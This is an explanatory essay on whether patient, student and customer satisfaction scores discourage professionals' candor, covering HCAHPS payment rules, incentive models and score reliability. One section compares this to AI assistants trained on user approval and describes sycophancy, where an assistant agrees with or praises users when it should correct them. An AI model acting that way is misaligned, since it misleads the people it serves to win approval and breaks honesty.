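# How satisfaction scores from patients, students and customers affect professional candor, and what this implies for AI assistants trained on user approval

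## What satisfaction scores are and why they might discourage candor

A satisfaction score is a number calculated from the ratings that patients, students or customers give a service or a professional. Hospitals, universities and businesses collect these scores to learn how well they serve people, and many also use them to set pay, decide promotions or publish comparisons. Professionals and researchers have long disagreed about whether this second use discourages candor. Candor here means telling people what is true or advisable when they would prefer something else, including by refusing a request, correcting them or giving a low mark.

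Aleksandra Zgierska, a family physician and addiction specialist at the University of Wisconsin, described a typical case to the journalist Kevin O'Reilly in *Patient satisfaction* (2012). Other doctors sent her patients whose growing reliance on opioid painkillers worried them. If she judged that opioids were wrong for a patient, she had to say no, and the patient might then fill in a questionnaire about her. Its top question was whether the patient was happy with how the physician had treated the pain. Her employer had recently begun to offer primary care doctors a 5% rise in base pay for meeting benchmarks that included patient satisfaction. Zgierska said that agreeing is easy and that she knew from experience how tempting it was, though she did not say that she had given in.

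### Who collects the scores and what depends on them

The main patient survey in American hospitals is HCAHPS, the hospital version of a family of standard surveys called CAHPS. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began developing it with the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) in 2002. According to CMS's *HCAHPS*, hospitals started using the survey in October 2006, and the public could compare their results from March 2008. *Development, implementation, and public reporting of the HCAHPS survey* (2010) reports that from July 2007 most hospitals had to submit survey data to receive their full annual payment increase, and that this rule brought in about 3,900 hospitals, or some 90% of the country's general acute care hospitals. Today more than 4,400 hospitals take part and nearly two million patients complete the survey each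 year, according to CMS's *Hospital CAHPS (HCAHPS)*.

At first hospitals earned the money by reporting their scores, whatever they were. In October 2012 Medicare began withholding 1% of hospitals' pay and returning it according to performance, with patient surveys making up 30% of the performance score. On O'Reilly's figures, the surveys therefore determined about 0.3% of that pay in the first year, and the share withheld was due to double by 2017. AHRQ (2023) also lists accreditation, quality improvement and research among the uses of CAHPS surveys.

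HCAHPS compares whole hospitals. The stakes for an individual doctor come mostly from the employer, which may run its own survey and write its own pay plan. The Hay Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 182 American health care organizations in 2011 and found that nearly two-thirds had annual incentive plans for doctors. Of those with plans, 62% counted patient satisfaction, up from 43% a year earlier. That 62% amounts to about four in ten of all the organizations surveyed. A plan may use a top-box score (the share of patients who choose the most favorable answer) or a percentile rank (the share of comparable doctors or hospitals that score lower).

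Universities have a longer history with ratings. Students at the University of Washington filled out what were arguably the first rating forms in the 1920s, according to *Student Ratings* (Kulik, 2001). The forms spread in the 1960s and 1970s as students demanded a voice in their institutions. They served mainly to help teachers improve until administrators began using them in the 1970s, according to the University of Kansas Center for Teaching Excellence. Kulik cites surveys in which 29% of American colleges used student ratings to evaluate teaching in 1973, 68% in 1983 and 86% in 1993. At his own institution, the University of Michigan, committees consulted the ratings for hiring, annual reviews, promotion, tenure, teaching awards and course assignments.

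End-of-course questionnaires, now usually called student evaluations of teaching, have become the most common way to judge teaching for hiring, tenure, promotion, contract renewal and merit raises, according to the American Sociological Association's *Statement on Student Evaluations of Teaching* (2019). Teachers on short contracts are the most exposed, since a small difference in average score can decide whether they keep their jobs. Some universities are now making personnel decisions less dependent on these evaluations. For example, the Salisbury University Faculty Senate's *Senate Recommendation to the Provost* (2025) would let a department drop student evaluations from its tenure and promotion guidelines if it adopts another tool for evaluating teaching.

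The best-known measure in business is the Net Promoter Score, which the consultant Fred Reichheld introduced in 2003. Customers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a company to a friend. The company subtracts the percentage who answer 6 or lower from the percentage who answer 9 or 10, so a 6 lowers the score as much as a 0. By 2020 at least two-thirds of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, used the score, according to Fortune's *The simple metric that's taking over big business*.

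Some companies also tie pay to the score. Half of the customer experience executives in a survey reported by CX Dive, a trade publication, said their firms pay employees for hitting score targets, and the health insurer Cigna announced that it would tie its top executives' pay to the score. Harvard Business Review's *Before you link pay to customer feedback* gives the example of Phones4U, a British phone retailer that gave the score more weight in its shop staff's pay. Reichheld himself calls it a horrible idea to reward or punish frontline staff based on the score, because they start to care about it and plead with customers for it.

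### Satisfaction, experience and outcome

AHRQ's *What Is Patient Experience?* distinguishes satisfaction, which is whether care met a patient's expectations, from experience, which is whether or how often something happened, such as a doctor explaining things clearly. People often use "patient satisfaction" for anything a patient reports on a form. Both satisfaction and experience differ from the outcome, which is whether the patient ended up better off. Suppose a patient with a cold asks for an antibiotic and the doctor declines. The patient may be displeased (satisfaction), may truthfully report that the doctor listened and explained the reasons (experience), and may recover without the side effects of a drug that would not have worked (outcome).

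Real questionnaires mix questions about experience with questions about satisfaction. HCAHPS mostly asks about experience, but it also asks patients for an overall rating of the hospital and whether they would recommend it, and both answers can reflect plain satisfaction. Dissatisfaction can also affect answers about experience. O'Reilly observes that patients who do not get what they expected may feel that the doctor did not listen, and may mark the doctor down on listening. A survey of experience is therefore better protected against resentment over a refusal than a survey of satisfaction, but evidence is needed to show how much better.

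The gap between satisfaction and outcome matters more because people often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they received good advice. Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car that needs only a small adjustment to its engine. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the owner can see that the problem has gone away but not that the repair was excessive. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, extend the point to lawyers, computer specialists and financial advisers, whose clients often cannot verify the quality of the service even after receiving it.

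Medicine adds a further difficulty because many illnesses go away on their own. A writer in ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, describes a patient who receives an antibiotic for a viral infection, which antibiotics can't treat. The illness clears up as it would have anyway, but the patient credits the drug and asks for it again at the next cold. If the doctor had refused, the patient would have recovered just as well but had nothing to be grateful for. The main reason to expect satisfaction scores to discourage candor in particular is that candor disappoints patients immediately, while its benefit is usually a harm that never occurs.

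The credence problem applies much less to an expert's manners than to the expert's judgment. Patients know whether a nurse answered the call button and whether they understood the discharge instructions, and AHRQ describes patients as the best and sometimes the only source on such matters.

### Four questions for the evidence

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Joshua Fenton, the physician who led a disputed 2012 study linking higher patient satisfaction to higher mortality, described the medical version to O'Reilly. He said that if the incentive to satisfy is too strong, doctors may start to see themselves more as service providers and less as people whose job is to give advice, welcome or not. Whether this happens in practice depends on the answers to four separate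 questions.

1. Does candor lower the rating?
2. Does the rating carry stakes?
3. Does the professional change conduct because of it?
4. Is the person served worse off?

The complaint that satisfaction scores harm people by discouraging candor is correct only if the answer to all four questions is yes, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

Poor ratings for strict marking upset a teacher but have no further consequences if only the teacher sees them, as was often the case before administrators began to use the results. Even when scores formally count, the stakes can be too small to matter. One doctor's refusals barely change a large hospital's average, and Ron Seifert of the Hay Group thought that bonuses below 5% of pay get nobody's attention. Mark Friedberg, a RAND Corporation researcher who helped to develop patient surveys, told O'Reilly that doctors need not worry much about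 a few angry patients, since every doctor has some and the purpose is to compare doctors with one another. That is reassuring if all doctors refuse requests about equally often, but less so for an addiction specialist, who probably has to refuse far more often than her colleagues.

Even when a lot depends on the score, a professional can respond in several ways. A doctor can hold firm and accept a lower score, or can refuse more skillfully. Experts O'Reilly consulted recommend listening with empathy, going through the options evenhandedly, asking the patient to put off the decision, and sitting down instead of standing. A professional can also try to raise the score directly. Fortune reports the familiar story of car salesmen who tell buyers that, without a 10, the salesmen won't be able to feed their own children. This distorts the score, but the salesman hasn't necessarily said anything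 untrue about the car.

It is also hard to show that the rating caused a change in conduct. Howard Brody, a retired family physician, pointed out that doctors want to please their patients anyway, so an unneeded prescription is not by itself evidence of the survey's influence. Fear of a bad score can also affect doctors when there is no real penalty. William Sullivan, who directed an emergency department near Chicago, refused to write a patient a note excusing her from work for a pimple on her nose, and later wondered whether she was among those who rated his department poorly. He could not find out, because most such surveys are anonymous. A doctor in his position might write the note to avoid a penalty that would never have come, so the answer to the third question could be yes even where the answer to the first is no.

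A doctor who wrote that note would have done the patient little harm, though the patient's employer would have lost a day's work. Prescribing an antibiotic for a virus is worse, because it exposes the patient to side effects with no prospect of benefit and helps resistant bacteria spread to other people. Sometimes the professional is mistaken, and giving way to the patient does some good.

### The case for the scores

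Before standard surveys existed, American patients had no sound way to compare how hospitals treated people. CMS set up HCAHPS partly to allow such comparisons and partly to give hospitals a reason to improve. Patients also notice failures that staff miss or do not report. In one comment that AHRQ reproduces, a parent says their son left the hospital with a medication he was allergic to, although the allergy was in his medical record. Another parent says that teams did not communicate with each other or with the family, so treatment was late or wrong. Kulik reports that supporters of student ratings likewise argue that the ratings give students more of a voice in their education.

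Scores can also discourage refusals that serve somebody else's interest. A doctor whose pay depends on cutting costs has a motive to say no, and the American Medical Association's policy is that physicians should press for incentives based on quality and patient satisfaction to offset those based only on cost. A low rating after a refusal may also be deserved, if the doctor was curt or did not examine the patient properly. For these reasons, few critics want to stop asking people what they think, and they mostly dispute how much should depend on the scores. The American Sociological Association, for example, objects to student evaluations as the sole evidence of good teaching but still recommends collecting student feedback.

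### AI assistants trained on user approval

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models that learn from a very large amount of text. Developers then train them to behave as assistants, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual method. People compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer, and their choices form the preference data. The developer uses these data to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The assistant then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A thumbs-up or star rating from an ordinary user can also serve as an approval signal. Developers now use other material too, including examples generated from written statements of how the assistant should behave, but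 human feedback is still central.

People compare the two because the person choosing between answers is in much the same position as the patient with a cold. That person chooses soon after reading, often before anyone has acted on the advice, and may not know enough to tell which answer is correct. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference data capture short-term preferences, so training on that data may fail to serve people's long-term interests. An assistant's lack of candor is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when it should correct them, qualify its answer or push back. A doctor sees the score, knows how much weight it deserves and can decide to ignore it, whereas the reward model's scores directly alter the assistant that gives the next answer.

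## Economic models of experts who are rewarded for approval

Since the early 1990s, economists have studied what happens when an employer pays people for the part of their work that it can measure. Their models show when a professional who responds to incentives would behave differently and when that would leave the client worse off, but they cannot show whether any real doctor or teacher gives worse advice to get a better score.

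In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom took their main example from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They thought a fixed salary would do less damage. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had given her geography students test answers to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be the better contract even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work and employees respond strongly to money.

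### A model with two tasks

A simplified version of their model fits satisfaction scores. Suppose an expert puts effort s into substance and effort p into pleasing. Substance means sound diagnosis, accurate advice and honest marks. Pleasing means whatever raises the client's rating without improving the advice, such as granting a request the expert thinks unwise. The effort costs the expert (s² + p²)/2, so each extra unit of either kind is harder than the last. Raters give substance a weight w and pleasing a weight v, so the satisfaction score is ws + vp. The employer pays the expert β per point, so β represents the stakes.

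The expert's pay minus the cost of effort is then β(ws + vp) − (s² + p²)/2. Adding a little more substance raises pay at the rate βw and the cost of effort at the rate s, so the expert adds substance until s = βw. The same reasoning gives p = βv.

Now suppose each unit of substance, s, is worth 1 to the client and each unit of pleasing, p, does harm h. The client's benefit is s − hp, which equals β(w − hv), so higher stakes (a larger β) help the client only if w is greater than hv. If clients benefit from the pleasing itself, as frightened patients do from a doctor's kindness, h is negative and higher stakes always help.

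If w = 0.4 and v = 0.8, raters respond twice as strongly to pleasing as to substance, and at β = 1 the expert supplies 0.4 of substance and 0.8 of pleasing. When h = 0.25, the client's benefit is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so even a badly skewed rating does some good because the pleasing is fairly harmless. When h = 0.75, the benefit is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, a net loss. Doubling the stakes to β = 2 doubles the gain or the loss. The expert behaves identically and earns the same score in both cases, so an employer who sees only scores cannot tell whether the client is better or worse off.

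So far, effort on one task has not made the other harder. But a doctor with fifteen minutes per patient who spends more time on reassurance has less time for examination. Adding a term csp to the cost of effort accounts for this. A positive c means that effort on one task makes the other harder, and a negative c means that it makes the other easier, as when careful listening both pleases the patient and improves the diagnosis. The expert then chooses s = β(w − cv)/(1 − c²) and p = β(v − cw)/(1 − c²). With the same weights and β = 1, the results are as follows.

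| How the tasks interact | Substance | Pleasing | Client's benefit, h = 0.25 | Client's benefit, h = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support each other (c = −0.25) | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Independent (c = 0) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Compete mildly (c = 0.25) | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.35 |
| Compete strongly (c = 0.5) | 0 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.60 |

When pleasing the client competes strongly with substantive work for the expert's effort, the expert stops doing the substantive work. The client is worse off, even though the pleasing itself does little harm. If the expert cares only about the total amount of effort and not how it is divided, all of it goes to the task with the greater reward, which here is pleasing the client.

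Most professionals would do some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that people enjoy working up to a point. In the two-task model, suppose the expert values each unit of substance at a, apart from any pay. With independent tasks, s becomes a + βw and the client's benefit becomes a + β(w − hv). The condition under which higher stakes help is unchanged, but the client now benefits even under a flat salary, and higher stakes can reduce that benefit. With a = 0.3 and h = 0.75, the client gains 0.3 when the expert earns a flat salary and 0.1 when β = 1. Above β = 1.5, the client's benefit is negative, so the client would do better with no expert.

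The risk is greater when a conscientious expert also has to divide limited effort between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a home remodeling contractor whose punctuality the owner can measure but whose courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice the owner can't. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured work and that the contractor can shift effort freely between tasks. On a fixed fee, the contractor will willingly put in a comfortable amount of effort and divide it as the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor will put all their effort into meeting the deadline, so the best contract has no bonus. Satisfaction scores add courtesy to what is measured but leave much of the advice unmeasured.

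### Paying for agreement

In the two-task model, problems arise because clients like the wrong things or cannot see the right ones. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) found a related problem even when the evaluator wants the truth. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best value for part of a design. A worker can study the question, and more effort produces a more accurate estimate. The boss also has a rough estimate. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so the boss cannot pay for accuracy and instead pays the worker more when their two estimates are closer.

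Paying a worker for reports close to the boss's own rough estimate works well as long as the worker has no idea what the boss thinks, because the best way to get near that estimate is to get near the truth. But suppose the worker's study points to 40 and the worker gets a hint that the boss believes 60. A report between the two will now probably pay better than 40. The surer the worker is of the boss's opinion, the closer the best report moves to 60. A worker who knows the opinion exactly can skip the study and report 60, so the boss learns nothing.

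In Prendergast's model, workers conform because their pay is designed to make them put in effort, not because the boss is vain. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. However, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can get workers both to make the effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, the problem is crude contracts, such as a bonus for reaching a satisfaction benchmark, rather than incentive pay itself.

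Hanson objects that the model fits real bosses badly. A boss who wanted independent advice would hide his opinion until the last moment, but bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests they do so partly because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Patients resemble the bosses Hanson describes more than those in Prendergast's model, because a patient who opens a visit by asking for an antibiotic has already told the doctor which answer will count as agreement.

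### When the right action looks bad

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) also removes the conflict of interest. Its honest expert, a car mechanic, wants exactly what the client wants but still has a reason to do the wrong thing. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the assumptions and the proof.

Motorists arrive one at a time, and each decides once whether to hire the same mechanic. A car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth G to the motorist, the wrong one costs a larger amount L, and not hiring the mechanic is worth zero. An honest mechanic shares the motorist's gains and losses, but there is a small chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. Later motorists can see which repairs the mechanic has done but not which repairs the cars needed.

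Let G = 1 and L = 2, and suppose 1% of mechanics are crooks. An honest mechanic replaces the engine in half of all cars and a crook replaces it in every car, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. Motorists stay away once they think the chance that he is a crook is more than two-thirds. Starting from 1%, it takes eight replacements in a row to reach that level. The argument then works backwards from that point.

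1. After seven replacements in a row, an honest mechanic meets a car that really does need a new engine. Replacing it would be right but would end the business. An unsuitable tune-up costs the mechanic 2 today but proves honesty, since a crook never does tune-ups.
2. A mechanic who values each future job at least three-quarters as much as the one before it chooses the tune-up.
3. The eighth motorist foresees this. An honest mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a crook will replace the engine whatever it needs, so the motorist stays away.
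4. Seven replacements are now enough to end the business, so the same temptation arises after six, then after five, and so on back to the first customer.

Motorists never hire the mechanic, although he is 99% likely to be honest. This version of the proof assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, they may sometimes hire him, but Ely and Välimäki show that the gains to both sides still shrink toward zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

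The predicted total collapse is unrealistic, since motorists do hire mechanics. It depends on customers reasoning through a long chain of other people's decisions. The temptation in the first step requires only an expert who knows that one more correct but suspicious-looking decision will drive customers away.

The kind of bad expert that clients fear determines which decision looks suspicious. If patients suspect doctors of refusing treatment to save money, an honest doctor may prescribe even when refusing would be justified. If they suspect doctors of handing out opioids too freely, an honest doctor may refuse a patient who needs them. Concern for reputation can therefore lead experts to act against their clients' wishes, which cannot happen in the two-task model. Wolitzky also describes a 2001 model by Stephen Morris in which advisers care mostly about being trusted later. In the first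 round, neither the honest adviser nor the biased one gives useful information, because each would otherwise choose whichever recommendation looked better.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) shows that the mechanic's problem arises more generally where clients can stay away and anything an expert might do to attract them has some chance of looking like the work of a bad expert. In one example, a teacher can teach well or poorly and can also manipulate the student evaluations. Good teaching produces good evaluations only nine times in ten, so even a good teacher risks a poor result. Manipulation removes that risk, but it also removes the reason to teach well, and students who foresee this don't take the class. The argument applies less well to compulsory courses, which students cannot avoid.

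Ely and colleagues also found that the problem disappears in some circumstances, including when a large enough share of experts act honestly whatever it does to their reputation. If these incorruptible experts and the crooks are both rare, however, the incorruptible experts must outnumber the crooks many times over. According to Ely and Välimäki, the parties can also avoid the loss when all of them have long-run objectives, as a family doctor and her regular patients might.

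### Predictions that evidence can test

In the two-task model with independent tasks, pleasing rises in proportion to the stakes, so a token bonus should change conduct very little. A good test would compare the same professionals before and after their employer changes the stakes. To be convincing, the study would also have to measure the harm done by pleasing, because quality and satisfaction can rise together while clients become worse off. In the harmful example above, where h = 0.75, higher stakes raise substance and the score, but they also increase the client's losses.

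Distortion should also be worse where raters can observe less. If raters in the harmful example saw substance more clearly, so that w rose from 0.4 to 0.7, the client's benefit would go from −0.2β to 0.1β and higher stakes would start to help the client. Tying a hospital's pay to satisfaction should therefore do more for how quickly nurses answer the call button than for what doctors prescribe. Prendergast (2003) observes in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that bureaucracies tend to exist where consumers cannot be trusted to choose well, yet consumer complaints are a primary means of overseeing them. Someone who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to complain, so complaints are least likely to expose officials who say yes too often.

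The other models suggest more specific comparisons. If doctors resemble Prendergast's yes-men, they should give way more often when patients say what they want before the examination than after it. If a teacher on a short contract resembles Ely and Välimäki's mechanic, the teacher should mark more cautiously when they could lose the job over one more bad set of ratings than when the job is safe.

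When clients observe quality well, the distortion can disappear, and concern for reputation may only make people work harder. The models differ on how well clients must observe it. In the two-task model, any improvement in observation helps, and the harm ends once w exceeds hv. In the mechanic model, Ely and colleagues show that the problem disappears if later motorists can see perfectly whether each repair was the one the car needed. If they learn only whether the repaired cars run, and that evidence is even slightly unreliable, a sufficiently patient mechanic still loses almost all the value of the business.

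## How satisfaction scores are calculated and how noisy they are

A real satisfaction score comes from a limited number of people and is adjusted, ranked and converted before any money depends on it, whereas in the economic models it is an exact total of whatever raters reward. HCAHPS is the easiest score to follow through every step because Medicare publishes its rules for hospitals in detail. An employer can apply the same arithmetic to one doctor, but with far fewer responses.

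### From a patient's answers to a hospital's score

Patients discharged since January 2025 receive a revised HCAHPS survey with 32 questions. According to CMS's *What's New* (2026), the agency added eight questions, dropped five, let hospitals send the survey by email first and began allowing other people to answer on a patient's behalf. It had already dropped the questions about pain for patients discharged from October 2019 onward, as National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0166* records. For three of the remaining questions, patients answer whether nurses never, sometimes, usually or always treated them with courtesy and respect, listened carefully and explained things understandably.

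CMS uses the share of top-box answers for its main published scores and for payment. CMS's *Summary Analyses* defines these answers as "always" for communication with nurses and 9 or 10 for the overall hospital rating. A top-box score therefore counts "usually" the same as "never."

| | Always | Usually | Sometimes | Average | Top-box score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Ames | 24 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 | 80% |
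| Dr. Boyd | 18 | 12 | 0 | 3.6 | 60% |

Dr. Ames looks much better on the top-box score, although a fifth of her patients had a poor experience and none of Dr. Boyd's did. CMS also publishes bottom-box scores, which would show the difference. In CMS's *Response to Comments* (2023), one commenter asked for averages because they reflect all patients, and the agency replied that its data catalog already contained them.

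The scoring method affects how much a refusal lowers a doctor's score. Top-box scoring counts only "always" answers, so a tactful refusal that turns an "always" into a "usually" lowers the score as much as a rude one that turns it into a "never." An average would fall less for the tactful refusal, but it would also let one furious patient lower the score three times as much as a mildly disappointed one.

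CMS then makes a case-mix adjustment, which estimates what each hospital would have scored if all hospitals had the same mix of patients. CMS's *Technical Notes for HCAHPS Star Ratings* (2026) lists the patient characteristics used in the adjustment: age, education, language, self-rated physical and mental health, type of care, whether the patient planned the stay, and how promptly the patient responded. Patients in worse health tend to give lower ratings, so if a hospital's patients rate their health one level worse than the national average, on a five-level scale from excellent to poor, CMS adds about a quarter of a point to the hospital's overall rating out of 10.

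None of these characteristics show whether the staff had to refuse a request. If a hospital turns down many requests for opioids, its score therefore isn't adjusted for those refusals, except where the patients are also sicker or younger. An addiction specialist would have the same problem if an employer used this method to score individual doctors.

CMS also adjusts scores for the survey method, such as mail or phone. In a large experiment in 2021, it randomly assigned patients to different methods. Based on the results, it subtracted 5.1 percentage points from the nurse communication scores of hospitals that surveyed only by phone, for patients discharged in 2023 and 2024, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Mode Adjustments of Top Box and Bottom Box Percentages*. Without that adjustment, a hospital could have raised its score by switching from mail to phone.

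### From the score to payment and stars

The Hospital Value-Based Purchasing program now withholds 2% of participating hospitals' base Medicare payments for inpatient care and redistributes all of it among them based on performance, as CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) explains. HCAHPS makes up a quarter of the performance score, so it determines about 0.5% of those payments, up from 0.3% in the program's first year. The other three quarters of the score cover deaths and complications, safety, and spending.

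If 85% of answers about nurse communication at a hospital were top-box in 2025, CMS would use that figure to calculate the hospital's payments from October 2026 to September 2027.

1. CMS compares the 85% with hospitals' results in 2023. The median then was 77.32%, and the average for the best tenth of hospitals was 86.30%, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024). A hospital below the median earns no achievement points, and one that reaches the higher figure earns 10. At 85%, the hospital earns about 8.
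2. CMS also awards up to 9 points for improvement and keeps whichever number is greater. A hospital that rose from 70% to 76% would still be below the median but would earn about 3 points for improving.
3. CMS does the same for communication with doctors, communication about medicines, discharge information, cleanliness and quietness, and the overall rating. It adds the points and then awards up to 20 more for consistency, which depend on the hospital's weakest result.
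4. The survey result counts for 25% of the hospital's total performance score.
5. CMS multiplies the 2% by the total score divided by 110, and then by a number that makes all the payments add up to the money withheld. eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* (2012), the government's online copy of the regulation, sets out this formula.

The last step in effect compares each hospital's total score with an average that gives more weight to hospitals with larger payments. If that average is 40, a hospital that scores 50 gets back 2.5%, a net gain of 0.5%. In a typical year, about half of the roughly 3,000 participating hospitals gain and half lose, according to Quality Reporting Center's *FY 2027 Baseline Measures Report Overview* (2025).

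This makes it possible to estimate how much a few unhappy patients cost a hospital. With 300 completed surveys, if three patients stop giving top answers about nurses, that score falls from 85% to 84%. The hospital then loses about one of the 10 points. CMS (2018) allotted 80 of the survey's 100 points to the separate topics and 20 to consistency. If today's six topics share the 80 points equally and the average total score is again 40, a hospital with $100 million in base payments would lose about $17,000. Spread over the whole medical staff, that loss gives any one doctor little reason to avoid refusing a patient's request.

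Payment depends on the overall rating but not on whether patients would recommend the hospital. The new topics from the 2025 revision, such as care coordination and information about symptoms, will not count toward payment until fiscal year 2030, when nine measures will enter the formula, according to CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024).

The public also sees star ratings, which CMS calculates from all the answers. In the agency's example, five patients rate a hospital's cleanliness 4, 4, 3, 2 and 4. The average is 3.4, which the case-mix adjustment lowers to 3.362. On a scale from 0 to 100 that becomes 78.73, and a correction for the survey method raises it to 79.20. The top-box score from the same answers would be 60% before any adjustment.

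CMS averages four quarters, rounds the result and uses a statistical procedure to divide hospitals into five groups with similar scores. For nurse communication, a hospital needs 87 to get more than one star and 94 to get five. On the original four-point scale, those scores are averages of 3.61 and 3.82, a difference of about a fifth of the step from "usually" to "always." A hospital needs at least 100 completed surveys to receive stars. At that minimum, one patient who answers "never" instead of "always" to all three nurse questions lowers the score by a full point. Only scores of 92 and 93 earn four stars, so two such patients are enough to make a four-star hospital lose a star.

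### How far chance moves a rank

Suppose that 85% of all a doctor's patients would give the top answer if asked, but only 30 respond. The score will differ from 85% because of which 30 they are. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of answers. Here it is √(0.85 × 0.15/30), or about 6.5 percentage points. About 95% of such samples will give a score within two standard errors of 85%, so the score could range from 72% to 98% with no change in the doctor's work.

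The effect on a percentile rank depends on how close together the other scores are. CMS's *HCAHPS Percentiles* (2026) covers 3,949 hospitals. Their median top-box score for nurse communication was 80%. Half scored between 76% and 84%, and nine in ten scored between 70% and 90%. A hospital with a true rate of 85% would therefore rank at about the 79th percentile. The table below estimates how far chance alone could move that rank.

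| Answers | Likely range of scores | Likely range of percentile ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 72% to 98% | 8th to above the 95th |
| 100 | 78% to 92% | 38th to above the 95th |
| 300 | 81% to 89% | 56th to 93rd |
| 1,000 | 83% to 87% | 69th to 86th |

A doctor who gets the top answer from 26 of 30 patients scores 87% and ranks at about the 85th percentile. If one of those 26 marks "usually" instead, the doctor falls to about the 71st percentile, and if two do, the doctor falls to the median.

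These ranks exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they come from the distribution of scores for hospitals, which average several hundred surveys each. Doctors' scores from 30 answers would be more spread out, partly because of chance, so changing one answer would move a doctor past fewer colleagues. A score that averages three questions is also a little steadier than one based on a single yes-or-no question. Still, an employer who compares doctors with a published hospital benchmark would see swings of about this size.

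Small samples may not explain every extreme score. In January 2026, CMS began excluding hospitals with fewer than 25 surveys from its national averages, and its July 2026 percentile table left them out too. The cutoff for the top 5% of hospitals on nurse communication was 92% in CMS's *HCAHPS Percentiles* (2025) and 90% in the July 2026 table. If chance had put small hospitals at both extremes, excluding them should have lowered the top cutoff and raised the bottom one, but the cutoff for the bottom 5% stayed at 70%. Hospitals with 6 to 24 beds averaged 86% on nurse communication, compared with 76% for those with more than 500, so some small hospitals may communicate better.

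### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation between doctors' scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences rather than chance. It equals B/(B + W/n), where B is the variance of the true scores, W is the variance of individual answers about the same doctor and n is the number of answers per doctor.

The hospital figures allow a rough estimate of reliability. Nurse communication scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so B is about 36. When 80% of answers are top-box, W is 80 × 20, or 1,600. If doctors differed from one another as much as hospitals do, a score from 30 answers would have a reliability of 36/(36 + 53), or about 0.4, so about 60% of the variation between doctors' scores would be due to chance. Reaching 0.7, a common minimum standard, would take about 105 answers, and reaching 0.9 would take 400. If doctors differed only half as much as hospitals,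 even 0.7 would take more than 400 answers. A doctor who gets 30 completed surveys a year would therefore need between three and a half and fourteen years to reach 0.7, and her practice could change completely in that time.

The same calculation applies to teachers, whose class sizes limit the number of answers. Suppose students' ratings of the same teacher on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, and teachers' true averages have a standard deviation of half a point. The average score from a lecture course with 100 completed forms then has a reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.71 for a seminar with 10 forms and 0.56 for one with five. Combining several courses raises reliability, but a teacher on a short contract may not have taught enough of them by the time the university decides whether to renew the contract.

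High reliability doesn't show that a score measures good work. If an addiction specialist's patients consistently mark her down for refusing opioids, her low score reflects a real difference from her colleagues, and the reliability formula counts it as a real difference. With enough surveys, her score could be very reliable but still very misleading about the quality of her advice.

### Who answers the survey

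Most patients do not respond. CMS's *HCAHPS Response Rate by Survey Mode* (2024) reports that hospitals' average response rates were 22% by mail, 27% by phone and 32% by mail with a phone follow-up among patients discharged in the year to June 2023. The previous year's rates were similar, at 21%, 25% and 33% (CMS, *HCAHPS Response Rate by Survey Mode*, 2023). Over a longer period, rates have fallen. PRC, a company that surveys patients for hospitals, reports that far fewer hospitals now reach 40% than once did, and puts the national rate for general hospitals at 20%. Rates also differ by state. CMS's *Summary of HCAHPS Survey Results* (2026) reports 18% in New Mexico and 34% in North Dakota.

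Young people are especially likely to be missing from mail surveys. Using CMS data, PRC reports that 9% of patients aged 18 to 34 answered mail surveys, compared with 20% for phone surveys. Among patients aged 55 to 74, about a quarter answered with either method. When hospitals switched from phone to mail, response rates fell from 11% to 6% among Black patients and from 12% to 9% among Hispanic patients. Case-mix adjustment can give the few young people who answer their proper influence, but it can't show whether those who didn't answer had a different experience.

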